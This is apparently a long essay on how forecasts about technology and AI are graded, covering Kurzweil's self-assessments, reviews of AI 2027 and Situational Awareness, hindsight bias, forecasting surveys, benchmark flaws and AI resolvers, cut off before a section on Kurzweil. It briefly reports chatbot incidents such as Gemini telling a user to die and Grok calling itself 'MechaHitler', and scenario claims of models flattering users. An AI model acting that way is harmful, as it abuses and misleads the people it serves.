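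In 2020 Armstrong measured how much graders agreed, using Kurzweil's predictions for 2019. This time 34 people made 3,078 assessments of 105 statements. They marked 50% as false, 15% as weakly false and 24% as true or weakly true. For each statement Armstrong calculated the standard deviation of the grades, which measures how widely they spread. It would be 0 if everyone chose the same grade, 1.4 if the grades were spread evenly over the five options, and 2 if half the graders chose "true" and the other half "false". The average was 0.97, which is closer to an even spread than to full agreement.

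All 34 assessors agreed on only five statements, all of which they rated "false". They disagreed most about one statement, whose ratings had a standard deviation of 1.7, close to the maximum. Armstrong suspected that they disagreed about what "everywhere" and "rarely an issue" required.

### Was the gap about words or about facts?

Lateness explains little of the difference between Kurzweil's grades and the volunteers'. Kurzweil argued that a prediction that came true a year or two late should count as correct, but only 12 of his 147 predictions depend on that argument. If those 12 were counted as wrong, his own grading would still give him 78%. Armstrong also gave him two extra years by telling the volunteers to count anything that had happened by 2011.

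The wording explains much more of the disagreement. Kurzweil begins his essay by defending seven predictions that critics had called false. For at least three of them, he and his critics hardly disagree about which products existed. One was that personal computers would be "commonly embedded in clothing and jewelry". Kurzweil marked it correct because people carried phones and music players in their pockets, and he cited a line of jackets with up to 24 hidden pockets for gadgets. Another was that most portable computers would have no keyboard, which depends on whether "portable computers" includes cameras and MP3 players or only laptops. He defended the third, about displays that project images onto the eye, by saying he had never claimed they would be common.

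Kurzweil interpreted numbers just as freely. He had predicted that people would typically have at least a dozen networked computers "on and around their bodies". In 2010 he got close to a dozen by picturing someone at a desk and counting the printer, and he added that new chips with several processor cores would soon bring the total above twelve. He graded the prediction as essentially correct.

Other disputes were about facts. Kurzweil had predicted that three-dimensional chips, which stack circuits in layers, would be in common use. In January 2010 he wrote that "many if not most" semiconductors were already built this way. Rennie replied in IEEE Spectrum that they were a niche product, and cited a market survey's forecast that they would have about 25% of the memory market and 6% of the rest by 2015. In his October essay Kurzweil narrowed his claim to say that stacking was usual in image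 sensors and in chips with tiny moving parts, but he still marked the prediction as correct.

Nobody has measured how much of the gap comes from each source. One of Armstrong's readers proposed showing the volunteers Kurzweil's arguments and seeing which grades they changed. Volunteers would revise a grade if they hadn't known about a product, but would keep it if they thought a jacket pocket didn't count as "embedded". Only about a quarter of the assessments came with comments, and Armstrong did not publish them because the volunteers had written them informally. Judging by the examples Kurzweil chose to defend, disagreements over words look more important than disagreements over facts.

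Armstrong's instructions also made a lower score likely. He told the volunteers to give "no 'benefit of the doubt'" when a statement was ambiguous. His example was "Two mighty towers will fall", which seems in hindsight to describe the attacks of September 2001 but could equally refer to two failing institutions or to a film of Tolkien's *The Two Towers*. He wrote that a prediction should be something a person in 1999 could have used to make a profit. Kurzweil resolved doubtful cases in his own favour. With rules this different, the two would have reached different totals even if they had agreed about every product on the market.

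Rennie's article contains a useful test for overgenerous readings. If a reading makes a forecast true on the day it was made, either the forecast was empty or the reading is wrong. Kurzweil said in a 2005 talk that computers would "disappear" by 2010, becoming so small that they would be embedded in clothes and surroundings. Smartphones and tablets could be said to have fulfilled this, but Rennie pointed out that the BlackBerry and the Treo, two early smartphones, had been on sale since 2002. On that reading, computers had already disappeared when Kurzweil gave the talk.

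### The verdicts on *AI 2027*

The AI Futures Project faced similar choices in February 2026 when it reviewed *AI 2027*'s qualitative predictions for 2025, and it concluded that most were on pace. Like Kurzweil, the group was grading its own work, but it was quicker to admit errors. For example, it had imagined the leading company 3 to 9 months ahead of its rivals and now estimated the real lead at 0 to 2 months.

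The group's most openly generous verdict was that the prediction about Slack and Teams had held up in "spirit", because people were using agents more and more autonomously. This reading is reasonable because the sentence just before the prediction in the scenario compares the AIs of 2025 to employees. A reader in April 2025 would therefore have taken autonomy to be the main point and Slack to be an example. The verdict would be harder to defend if the group had relied only on its memory of what it meant.

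The scenario predicted that by late 2025 there would be no more incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024, such as Google's Gemini telling a user to die. In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, praised Hitler on X and called itself "MechaHitler". The AI Futures Project listed this as a potential counterexample but pointed to the scenario's footnote 27, which explains that the earlier incidents were interesting because users did not seem to have prompted them. Grok's behaviour was partly prompted and partly autonomous, so the group left the question open.

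The group published the footnote with the scenario, so it was not an excuse invented afterwards. But the footnote does not cover mixed cases. The prediction was that there would be no such incidents, so a single one refutes it. If Grok's own contribution was substantial, the prediction should count as a miss.

The scenario also describes models as "frequently updated" by late 2025. The group marked this as correct, noting that companies were releasing models more often and that GPT-4o, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 were probably built on the same base model. The shared base model is a common guess among outsiders that OpenAI has not confirmed. A reader gave the prediction only a B or B-minus because the scenario never specified what "frequently" meant. He had imagined a model that trains on the latest news every day or week. One of the authors replied on the AI Futures Project's blog that the scenario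 places this kind of continual learning in early 2027, so it was wrong to read it into the 2025 chapter.

The reply is convincing because anyone can check it against the text. It rules out the reader's interpretation without supplying another, so "frequently" could still mean every month or every year. Rennie's test also suggests that the prediction was easy. OpenAI had already released several versions of GPT-4o in 2024, so on a loose reading, companies were updating their models frequently before *AI 2027* came out.

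The same reader pointed out that the group had not graded a prediction that had gone badly. *AI 2027* had given him the impression that a company would use its best model privately for at least four months, but in early 2026 the public seemed to get the best coding agents after about one month. An author agreed and said he had forgotten to mention it.

Another reader raised a more basic problem. Many of the passages on late 2025 describe Agent-1, a model the scenario's fictional company has just trained. From a graph the group had published in April 2025, the reader worked out that Agent-1 should complete, with 80% reliability, tasks that take a person between one working week and one month. No such model existed yet, so the reader asked how the claims about it could be mostly correct.

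Grading the claims about "Agent-1" depends on what the name refers to. A grader can check whether the leading company's model at the end of 2025 flattered its users or was good at hacking, but if the name means a model with a particular level of ability, there was nothing to grade. The first reading works for claims about behaviour, since a weaker model can also flatter users. But the scenario also describes Agent-1 as "great at helping with AI research". The group acknowledged that real AIs were helping with coding and much less with other parts of research, but said it had not predicted that AIs would be great at all of AI research. That is the most favourable reading of the sentence, and most people who read it in April 2025 would probably have expected more than help with coding.

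Loose evidence can cause the same trouble as loose predictions. In the scenario, Agent-1 could offer "substantial help to terrorists designing bioweapons". The group judged this prediction on track because OpenAI and Anthropic had moved their models to higher risk levels for biology. A commenter objected that both companies had done so as a precaution. Anthropic had written that it "could not rule out" the need for the stricter level, which is a much weaker claim than that the model could help a terrorist.

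Some claims about Agent-1's inner goals are very hard to check. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the AI Futures Project's review argued that, until something goes wrong, nobody can grade a claim that a model is aligned (has the goals its makers intended).

### Three rules for reading a prediction

Graders can settle the meaning of a loosely worded prediction by asking what its author intended, which reading is most defensible, or how a careful reader would have understood it at the time. They often apply one of these rules without saying which.

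Going by intention makes sense when forecasters want to correct their own thinking. If Kokotajlo knows that he meant autonomy when he wrote about Slack, he should check for autonomy. The rule is less useful for outsiders, because they can't see what an author had in mind and the author may misremember it. Grading by the most defensible reading protects forecasters from pedants, who can make almost any sentence false by taking it literally. But it also protects forecasters who were wrong, because a vague sentence nearly always has some reading that fits what happened.

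Armstrong chose the third rule. He described predictions as acts of communication, valid only if the reader understands them correctly, and he asked his volunteers how someone in 1999 would have imagined a future in which people "routinely" use mobile phones. This is the fairest rule for judging whether a forecast was useful, because people had to act on the words they were given. It can also favor the author. Kurzweil noted that his sentence about keyboards came from a passage on devices that make phone calls and give directions. A careful reader of the whole passage in 1999 would have thought of something more like a phone than a laptop.

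The June 2026 scorecard for *Situational Awareness* explicitly adopts this rule. Where Aschenbrenner's essay is ambiguous, the scorecard grades what a careful reader would have taken from it in 2024, "not the most defensible retreat available in hindsight". According to the scorecard, this choice affects its only verdict of "wrong", on the forecast that open-source AI would fade while secret algorithms gave American companies a lasting advantage. By mid-2026 the Chinese models DeepSeek V4 and Qwen 3.7 Max, which anyone can download, were about three to six months behind the best proprietary models and cost far less to use.

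Aschenbrenner was right on a narrower reading, because the best models were still proprietary. The scorecard rejects this reading because his policy advice depends on the broader one. He wanted the United States to guard its algorithms and models like state secrets, which would achieve much less if a rival could download something nearly as good a few months later. This argument is strong because it relies on the essay's logic rather than a guess about what people were thinking in 2024.

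A commenter accepted that the forecast was wrong but not that it was clearly wrong. He thought the open models were far behind, and he saw the heavy investment in the leading companies as a sign that investors believed in their advantage. The grader replied that the prediction contained two claims. The claim that open source would fade was wrong, but the claim that proprietary companies had a lasting advantage was still unsettled. He kept the single verdict of "wrong". It would have been better to grade the claims separately, since he had judged only one of them wrong.

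### Why hindsight makes this difficult

All three rules require a grader to reconstruct what somebody thought before the outcome was known. Psychologists have found that people do this badly. In February 1972, shortly before President Nixon's visit to China, Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked Israeli students to estimate the probability of 15 possible events on the trip, such as a meeting between Nixon and Mao. They did the same for his visit to the Soviet Union that May. Afterwards, without warning, they asked the students to remember their estimates, or reconstruct any they had forgotten, and then to say which events had happened.

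Fischhoff and Beyth, in *I Knew It Would Happen* (1974; journal version 1975), found that the probabilities students remembered giving had moved towards the outcome. When students believed an event had happened, about three-quarters of them generally remembered giving it a higher probability than they had. The share was 67% after two weeks and 84% after three to six months, though the difference falls just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. According to the line fitted to the data, a student who had given an event a 20% chance and later believed it had happened would typically remember having said about 61%.

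The effect was weaker for events that the students believed had not happened. Only 57% of the students generally remembered giving these events lower probabilities than they had. The analyst Richards Heuer wrote in a chapter published by the CIA (1999) that the bias grew with time for both kinds of event, but in the original figures it grew only for events that had happened. For the others, the share of students who showed the bias fell from 64% after two weeks to 51% after several months.

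Hindsight also distorts judgements about what other people could have known, which matters more for outside graders. Heuer describes experiments in which people read a 150-word account of an unfamiliar event, such as the war between the British and the Gurkhas in 1814, and estimated the probability of four possible outcomes. People who did not know the result gave a British victory a 33.8% chance. Those who had been told that the British won gave it 57.2%, although they were supposed to judge only from the account. Across six such experiments with 547 people, being told that an outcome had occurred roughly doubled the probability people gave it.

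The experimenters then asked some people to answer as others would if they did not know the result, but this made little difference. That is a problem for the third rule of reading, because Armstrong's volunteers had to do something very similar when they imagined themselves in 1999. The experimenters also warned one group about the bias beforehand, but those people tried to compensate for it and could not.

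These experiments measured how people remember and judge probabilities, so they don't prove that authors misremember what they meant by "common" or "frequently". Authors probably do, though, because in both cases people are trying to recover an earlier state of mind after learning what happened next. The bias itself is well established. The review *Hindsight Bias* (2012) counts more than 800 papers that discuss it, with evidence from around the world and from both the young and the old.

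Hindsight can also push two graders in opposite directions. An author who now finds the outcome natural may feel that the old sentence obviously referred to it, and so count a doubtful case as a hit. A critic may feel that anyone could have seen the outcome coming and dismiss a real hit as trivial. When two of Armstrong's readers argued over whether China's growth was foreseeable in 1999, one called it obvious and the other accused him of hindsight bias.

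### Words that mean different odds

Readers may understand the same word differently even before anything has happened. In 1951 American intelligence analysts reported that a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia that year was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, one of the officials responsible, had meant about a 65% chance. A State Department official told Kent he had thought the phrase meant something much less likely. Kent then asked the colleagues who had approved the wording with him what they had taken it to mean, and their answers ranged from about 20% to 80%. He described this in a 1964 essay on words for probability.

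Scenario writers use many words that readers interpret differently. When Aschenbrenner calls AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible", a reader who takes that to mean 30% and a reader who takes it to mean 70% will disagree about how much a miss should count against him, and they can't tell from the text which reading is right. Words of quantity and frequency cause the same problem. Armstrong told his volunteers to decide for themselves what "many", "most" and "routinely" meant. This acknowledged the ambiguity, but it meant that they would not all be grading the same claim.

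Vague language kept Heuer from properly repeating the memory experiment at the CIA. He needed analysts who had given numerical probabilities for events that had then clearly happened or not, but he found only a few because the agency rarely stated its estimates in numbers. These analysts' answers tended to support the earlier findings, but he said the results were not clear-cut.

### How experts explain their misses

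Forecasters who accept that an event did not happen as they said can still avoid concluding that they were wrong. Tetlock followed experts' political predictions for about two decades and then asked them about the results. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) he lists seven defences that they used:

- The conditions attached to the prediction were never met.
- An outside shock intervened.
- The predicted event almost happened.
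- It has not happened yet, but it will.
- Politics is too unpredictable for such a test to mean anything.
- The error was the right one to make, because the opposite error would have been worse.
- An unlikely outcome simply happened to occur.

Any of these arguments may be true. A forecaster who gives events a 90% chance should be wrong one time in ten, and outside shocks do happen. Tetlock was suspicious because experts who had been wrong found these arguments more persuasive than experts who had been right did. People whose predictions come true rarely say that they were lucky or that the prediction nearly failed.

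Reinterpreting the wording is even more convenient, because it leaves no miss to explain. Kurzweil relied on the timing argument for only 12 predictions. For others, such as computers embedded in clothing, he counted a hit by reading the wording broadly.

### Reducing the room for argument

Using several graders shows readers how uncertain a verdict is. One person's marks can't show which sentences are too vague to grade, but the standard deviations for Kurzweil's 2019 predictions do. Graders should work without seeing one another's answers, as Armstrong's nine did and the Youtopia group did not. But adding graders won't remove a bias they share. If they all follow an instruction to give no benefit of the doubt, their average will be strict however many there are.

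One of Armstrong's readers suggested a way to measure how much grades depend on a prediction's wording rather than on what happened. Half the graders would see a prediction such as "technology X will be ubiquitous" and the other half would see "technology X will not be ubiquitous", without knowing who wrote either. If 60% of the first half and 55% of the second marked their version as true, the total of 115% would show that some graders were accepting whichever version they saw.

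Fixing the meaning in advance is more effective because it leaves less to reconstruct. Heuer notes that people may be able to remember their earlier judgements if they stated them precisely and not much time has passed. Footnote 27 of *AI 2027* specified which incidents counted, and one more sentence about mixed cases might have settled the argument over Grok. Graders can also fix the meaning themselves while events are still unfolding. The *Situational Awareness* scorecard sets out what would change its verdicts. For instance, its verdict on open source will go back to "open" if the best open models fall more than about 18 months behind for two generations in a row.

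For old texts with no such definitions, it may help to ask, as Heuer recommends, whether the opposite outcome would have been a surprise. A grader could adapt this question by writing down, before looking at the evidence, what would have made the prediction false. For example, "Models are frequently updated" might count as false if the leading companies went six months without an update. If the grader can't think of any result that would count as a miss, they should leave the sentence out of the score. Heuer says only that the question may work, and he cites no experiment that tested it.

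When graders publish their reasons, readers can correct the mistakes that remain. Kurzweil's grades were far too generous, but he explained them over more than a hundred pages, so anyone can see that he counted a printer as a computer on or around the body and decide whether to accept that. The AI Futures Project also gave its reasons, and within weeks its readers found a missing prediction and questioned the evidence on bioweapons. Armstrong's volunteers were more independent than either, but without their comments nobody can tell which of their 245 "false" and "weakly false" verdicts came from a strict reading and which from not knowing that a product existed.

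## Do precisely worded questions avoid these disputes?

Numbers, dates and a named source for the answer would have prevented much of the arguing over Kurzweil's "commonly" and *AI 2027*'s "frequently". The usual advice is therefore to replace a scenario's sentences with exact questions before anyone knows the outcome. A survey about AI progress in 2025 is a good test of this advice because it covers many of the same topics as *AI 2027*, and its organisers published the questions, rules and verdicts.

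AI Digest, a website that explains developments in AI, ran the survey from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) sets out the survey's eleven questions. Five asked for the best score any AI would reach by the end of 2025 on a benchmark, a standard set of test problems. Four asked whether OpenAI would report higher risk levels for its models. The other two asked about AI companies' revenue and the share of Americans who name technology as the country's most important problem.

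The organisers kept answers from 421 people, most of whom had heard of the survey through AI Digest's newsletter or its posts on X. Epoch AI, a research group, analysed the results with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project. It found that 73% of respondents claimed some experience in AI, though most of those had five years or less. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. The survey therefore measures the foresight of people who already shared much of *AI 2027*'s outlook. These were their median forecasts for the questions with numerical answers:

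| Question | Starting figure given | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; a strong human solution scores 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing faults in real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2%, later 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
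| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

Readers can see at once that the forecasters were close on most benchmarks, too cautious about hacking, and too low on revenue by a factor of nearly two. Respondents could also give a range they thought was 80% likely to contain the answer. For SWE-bench Verified, 87% of these ranges contained the answer, but for revenue only 58% did. Graders could not measure error or confidence this way from a sentence in a story.

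The combined FrontierMath forecast was accurate partly by luck. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open and reported a score of about 24%, when the previous best had been 2%. The median forecast before the announcement was below 24%, and the median afterwards was somewhat too high. The combined median of 40% fell between the two and almost exactly matched the outcome.

### Gaps in the small print

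The organisers still had to make judgements when they resolved the questions, and the match between 1.1 and 1.13 on RE-Bench is less exact than it looks. The question specified the seven original tasks, but the score used to resolve it came from Google's Gemini 3 Pro on only five. The highest achievable score ranges from 1.25 to 2.53 across tasks, so the maximum five-task average could be anywhere from 1.54 to 2.03, depending on which two are missing. Epoch AI adds that other models might have scored higher if someone had tested them.

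The OSWorld benchmark's maintainers changed most of its tasks in July 2025, halfway through the year that people were forecasting. Epoch AI first reported the year's best score as 66.3%, and its later correction to 72.6% doubled the forecasters' error.

The questions on risk caused more trouble. They relied on OpenAI's scale for rating how dangerous its models were, which OpenAI replaced in April 2025. The new scale doesn't cover persuasion, so the question on persuasion had no answer. It also tracks biological and chemical risks differently, and Binksmith and colleagues announced in May that the question on these weapons would resolve as ambiguous. Epoch AI's later table lists the answer as "Yes", on the grounds that GPT-5.2 seems to have met the old threshold. The median forecaster had given "Yes" a 30% chance, so this verdict counts against most respondents, whereas the May verdict would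 have removed the question from everyone's score. Either verdict is defensible, but the question was about what OpenAI would report, and a grader has to decide whether a report on a new scale answers it.

Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project was responsible for the resolutions and the scoring method. He also entered the survey but, because of this role, stayed anonymous on the leaderboard, as he explains in the project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. He therefore could not gain publicly from a favourable verdict, but outsiders also can't check whether the doubtful verdicts helped him.

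### A disputed starting point

Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher, came third in the survey but wrote that she had "completely bombed" the revenue question. On her blog, Planned Obsolescence, she recalled predicting about $17 billion, when the answer was about $30.5 billion. She put the survey's starting figure at roughly $4.5 billion, so she had expected revenue to grow to about 3.8 times that amount, and it apparently grew to 6.8 times.

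A friend then told Cotra that revenue at the end of 2024 had been about $6.4 billion. The survey had used an August 2024 figure for OpenAI, and Epoch AI also arrived at $6.4 billion using later numbers for OpenAI and Anthropic. From that starting point, revenue grew about 4.8 times. If Cotra had applied her multiple of 3.8 to the better figure, she would have predicted about $24 billion and fallen short by 21% instead of 44%.

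The correction doesn't change the resolution, because the question asked for an amount and $17 billion was far too low. The survey's notes also gave the date of the OpenAI figure, so a careful respondent could have adjusted for it. But the corrected comparison is the better measure of how well Cotra judges growth, and it shows a moderate error. The correction doesn't excuse the respondents as a group. Epoch AI found that many had assumed growth of two or three times a year, and even tripling $6.4 billion gives only $19.2 billion.

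Cotra rejected a more convenient excuse for her miss, which was that she had misread the question. It concerned annualised revenue, meaning December's revenue multiplied by 12, but she had read it as revenue for the whole of 2025, which was close to the $17 billion she had forecast. She then realised that she had probably produced her forecast by multiplying the survey's starting figure, which was annualised, so the misreading could not explain the miss.

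The starting figures given in a survey's questions can also go out of date while the survey is open. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), respondents to a survey that opened on 20 April 2026 were told that the best AI could do software tasks that take people 1.5 hours with 80% success. METR, which measures this, added a stronger model on 8 May, before the survey closed.

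### When a benchmark stops measuring

A benchmark can lose its value before a question about it closes. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 bugs from public software projects, with automated tests to check each fix. In February 2026 OpenAI said the benchmark was no longer useful, according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026). Models had seen some of the problems during training, and many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions.

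In *AI and Its Consequences*, Khoja gave an 85% chance that a leading system would pass 90% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of August 2026. A score above 90% might now reflect memorised answers, and a lower one might reflect faulty tests. The question still has a correct answer, but that answer is much weaker evidence of coding ability than it would have been when Khoja posed the question.

OpenAI's finding also affects how to interpret the 2025 result. When Epoch AI considered why scores had stopped at 81% instead of 88%, it doubted that flawed problems were responsible, because other analyses had put the error rate at 5% to 10% and at least one model had solved 87% of the problems at some point. Both arguments are weaker if models had memorised some answers and the tests were worse than people thought. The forecasters were still wrong about the score, but their view of AI's abilities may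 have been more accurate than that error suggests.

Question writers can plan for a test being replaced. The AI Futures Project and AI Digest ran another survey for 2026, which took forecasts until 25 January on questions that stay open until the end of December. One question is how quickly METR's "time horizon" is doubling. The time horizon is the length of task that an AI can complete about half the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. Manifold has a betting market on the same question, *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?*, whose rules allow the resolver to use an updated set of tasks if it is a "clear successor with comparable difficulty". The question can then be resolved even if the old test is retired, though somebody must still decide what counts as comparable.

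Forecasters can also account for the possibility that an outcome can't be measured accurately. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, Cotra explains that her median forecast for the longest time horizon reported by the end of 2026 was 24 hours, a little above the trend. She gave no official figure for her 80th percentile, only a guess of about 40 hours, because she expected that METR couldn't accurately measure a horizon that long.

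### Correction or excuse?

Sometimes a benchmark or poll works as designed but doesn't measure what the forecaster had in mind. The survey's question about public concern used a Gallup poll that asks Americans to name the most important problem facing the country. Forecasters expected 2% to give answers that Gallup classifies as "advancement of computers/technology", and the result was about 0.6%, depending on which months one averages. The figure hardly moved in 2026, when Gallup (2026) recorded less than 0.5% in six of the seven months to July and 1% in April.

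In August 2026 the AI Futures Project said its biggest predictive error in *AI 2027* was about public salience, or how much AI is on people's minds. It wondered whether it should have picked a better measure, since AI seemed much more salient than a year earlier but the survey showed no progress. This is plausible, because someone afraid of losing a job to AI might well answer "unemployment", and a person can think about AI every day without ranking it above inflation. A different Gallup survey found that Americans had become less favourable towards AI in 2026, so opinion was moving on other questions. But Kurzweil also found a better measure after the event, through his reading of "embedded in clothing".

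A useful test is whether the grader would have made the same change after a favourable result. If Gallup's figure had risen to 3%, the AI Futures Project would probably have recorded a success without asking whether the poll measured salience properly. By this test, the complaint is an excuse when applied to the 2025 and 2026 grades, though it may be good advice for choosing the next question. The fair course is to record the miss and use a better poll for predictions that are still open.

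Nobody can observe what a grader would have done had the result been different, but the date of an objection or decision is good evidence. Cotra called the Gallup measure "awkward" in January 2026, when she made a new forecast of 2% for December. She would have preferred the median rank of AI among issues, but knew of no regular poll that measured it. Because she objected before the result, she can't have been trying to escape it. xAI gained revenue unrelated to AI when it bought the social network X in 2025. The organisers announced in May, long before they knew the total, that they would count only its AI-related revenue, so they can't have been trying to escape the result either.

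The reason for changing a measure also matters. OpenAI's complaints about SWE-bench Verified apply whether scores are high or low, so even a forecaster who had predicted exactly 81% would have to accept them. But hardly anyone looks for faults in a measure that has just confirmed a forecast, and the missing RE-Bench tasks attracted little attention because the forecast was right.

Critics, too, should apply the same measure whether it helps or hurts a forecaster. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, predicted in 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of the code within three to six months. *2025 in AI predictions*, an annual review of such claims, marked this "False in the relevant sense", saying that the number of lines is not a relevant metric. That may be right, since many lines of code are trivial. But "90 percent of the code" most naturally means 90% of the lines, and a reviewer who ignores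 line counts here should also ignore them when they count against a forecaster.

### Ten tasks at 80% and 20%

Cotra's other predictions for 2026 still take a lot of judgement to grade because they have no benchmark. She used the paired 80% and 20% targets described earlier. Most of the task descriptions are long and specific. For instance, she gave an 80% chance that an AI would be able to organise a birthday party with about 20 guests, a themed cake, a budget and dietary restrictions.

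Cotra scored all ten in August with the help of two AI models, in a post on Planned Obsolescence (2026). Some were easy to grade. Several AI systems had achieved perfect scores at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad, which settled the easier mathematics task, and no AI had come close to organising a wedding for 100 guests. The birthday party was harder to grade. One model rated it as probably done but undocumented, and the other rated it as not done. Cotra leaned towards the second view but called the result unclear, partly because having an AI organise a child's party might take more money and preparation than anyone would spend on one. In January she had written that the AI's budget should be comparable to the cost of paying a person. She had no trial to judge from, and better wording would not have provided one.

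The harder mathematics task was to "write a paper that could get published" in a top journal or conference, starting from scratch. By August, AI agents had settled more than a dozen open questions with computer-checked proofs, and Cotra at first thought the task was done. Readers objected that the agents couldn't explain their research well enough to write the paper. She conceded that this made the prediction ambiguous, but considered it beaten "in spirit" because she had been thinking mainly of the mathematics. She also joked that AI writing was so poor that the literal task might still be undone at the end of the year. The word "paper" had seemed exact in January because nobody expected an AI to be better at proving a theorem than at describing it.

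Her reading makes her forecast look worse, because she had given the task only a 20% chance. This is some evidence that she didn't choose the reading to improve her score.

### AI models as resolvers

If exact questions still need judgement, a neutral resolver might at least apply it consistently. *2025 State of AI Report and Predictions* proposed using AI for this. Its author set up betting markets on the report's forecasts and promised to resolve them by the report's own grades or, if there were none, by giving the exact wording to Anthropic's strongest model. The earlier trial was not encouraging, since o3-mini's judgements differed widely from Spicer's, but newer models that can search the web do much better on questions with written rules.

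Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, had AI agents write 1,499 questions about late 2025 and resolve them in January 2026. Three copies of an agent based on Gemini 3 Pro looked up each answer, and a fourth agent, based on Claude Opus 4.5, joined in when they disagreed. An expert checked 100 of the questions and found two wrong answers and two questions that the system had answered but should have annulled because the required source had no data.

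The missed annulments are the more worrying errors for anyone grading predictions. The expert annulled 3 questions out of 100, but the system annulled only 5 out of 1,499, all on the advice of the fourth agent. The Gemini agents alone would have annulled none, because they tended to accept search results without checking whether the rules allowed the source. A grader that did the same would confidently grade even the vague sentences in a scenario.

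Disagreement between models is a useful warning that their answer may be wrong. Kota (2026), in *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*, tested three cheaper or older models on 1,189 questions from Kalshi, a regulated prediction market. By voting, the models resolved 83.4% correctly, only one percentage point more than the best model alone, because they often made the same mistakes. When they could read and respond to one another's answers, accuracy fell to about 76%, as models abandoned correct answers for wrong ones that others gave confidently. But on the 47% of questions where all three agreed with high confidence, they were right 97.9% of the time. That implies an accuracy of only about 71% on the rest, which Kota recommends sending to people.

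Exact wording prevents most disputes. In *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*, Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026) found that 558 of about 140,000 questions (0.4%) on Polymarket, another prediction market, were disputed. One of them, with more than $200 million traded on it, was whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, would wear a suit before July 2025. He appeared at a NATO summit in a dark jacket, shirt and trousers. Polymarket leaves such cases to a vote among holders of a digital token, and the final ruling was that he had not worn a suit.

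The best model agreed with the final ruling on 89.6% of 259 disputed questions. However, the voters who made those rulings may have been wrong, and the researchers only instructed the models to ignore anything published after the ruling. The models were poor at predicting which questions would be disputed. Given only the rules and dates, the best of four was right 57% of the time, when guessing would be right 50% of the time. Wen and colleagues conclude that disputes come mainly from later events, not from unclear wording. The suit dispute suggests that the two are hard to separate, because the word "suit" was clear enough until somebody wore something that was nearly one.

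### What exact questions leave out

Question writers get this clarity by discarding most of what they might have asked. Bosse and colleagues' agents drafted 14,073 questions, but only 1,499 remained after the system removed duplicates and anything that seemed unclear, uninteresting or hard to check. A scenario's most important claims would often fail such a filter. The endings of *AI 2027*, for example, depend on the AIs' goals, which nobody can look up as they would a benchmark score or a company's reported revenue.

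The claims that can be worded precisely are also unrepresentative. Cotra notes that she chose her tasks partly because they were easy to specify, and that this made them disproportionately easy for AI. Companies can more readily train a model on problems whose answers a computer can check, so progress tends to be fastest where exact questions are easiest to write. Progress in mathematics was far ahead of Cotra's expectations, while progress in party planning, which requires dealing with people over several weeks, roughly matched them. Epoch AI makes a similar point about RE-Bench, whose tasks are tidy and give quick feedback, unlike research in a company with millions of lines of code.

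The bias doesn't always make AI look more useful than it is. Revenue is easy to state exactly and reflects what customers will pay for, and it grew much faster than the forecasters expected. But a grader who used only the five benchmarks would have concluded that the forecasters predicted 2025 very well, and would have missed their large errors on revenue and public concern.

Forecasters can keep a broad question by asking how a panel of people will answer it later. The Forecasting Research Institute did this when it asked AI experts in a survey to predict how others would judge which of several scenarios had come closest to reality. It first reported the answers as the probabilities of the scenarios themselves, but an expert who thinks rapid progress is 20% likely may not expect 20% of the panel to choose it. The institute corrected its report after readers pointed out the difference, according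 to the comments on its *Introducing LEAP*.

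## Is a prediction that comes true early or late a hit?

An exact forecasting question has a closing date, and an event that happens a week later doesn't count. The chapters of a scenario also have dates, such as "2024" or "Mid 2025". But readers often feel that an author who foresaw an event and put it in the wrong year deserves some credit, though graders disagree about how much.

### The case for strict dates

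The State of AI Report gives no credit for events that come after its twelve-month deadline, on the grounds that "a forecast that cannot be wrong on time is not a forecast". In 2018 it predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean semiconductor companies would become an explicit part of the US-China trade war. A year later it graded this "Did not happen". By 2022 chips were central to American export controls, but the prediction is still listed as a miss. A 2023 prediction that somebody would spend more than $1 billion on training a single model is also listed as a miss, although this happened later.

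The date often contains most of the information in a prediction. In 2021 the State of AI Report predicted that ASML, a Dutch maker of chip-making machines, would reach a market value of $500 billion, but in October 2022 it was worth about $165 billion. Few people would have disputed that a successful company might be worth $500 billion one day.

People also act on predicted dates. Kurzweil, who grades his own dates leniently, wrote that he took up forecasting because he had realised that inventors succeed or fail by their timing. He thinks most inventions fail because they come before the technology they need is ready or after the opportunity has passed, not because they don't work.

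The State of AI Report attributes its misses to "timing, more than direction", but its scorecard in *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) only partly supports this. Eight of the 23 misses have the word "yet" in their verdict, and the predictions about chip access and ASML bring the number of apparent timing misses to ten. One of the eight was that Anthropic would establish itself as a "third pole" of AGI research by 2022. That was clearly a matter of timing, because Anthropic has since become one of the leading AI companies. But "yet" doesn't prove that an event happened later, and some misses were wrong about direction. For example, the report predicted that investment in humanoid robots would trail off, but it rose from $1.4 billion to $3 billion.

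The report has also broken its own rule at least once. In 2023 it predicted that a generative AI media company would be investigated for misuse during the 2024 US election campaign. It gave the verdict "Not yet, but there's still time" and graded the prediction a partial, but it graded other predictions with a "not yet" as misses.

### Kurzweil's case for tolerance

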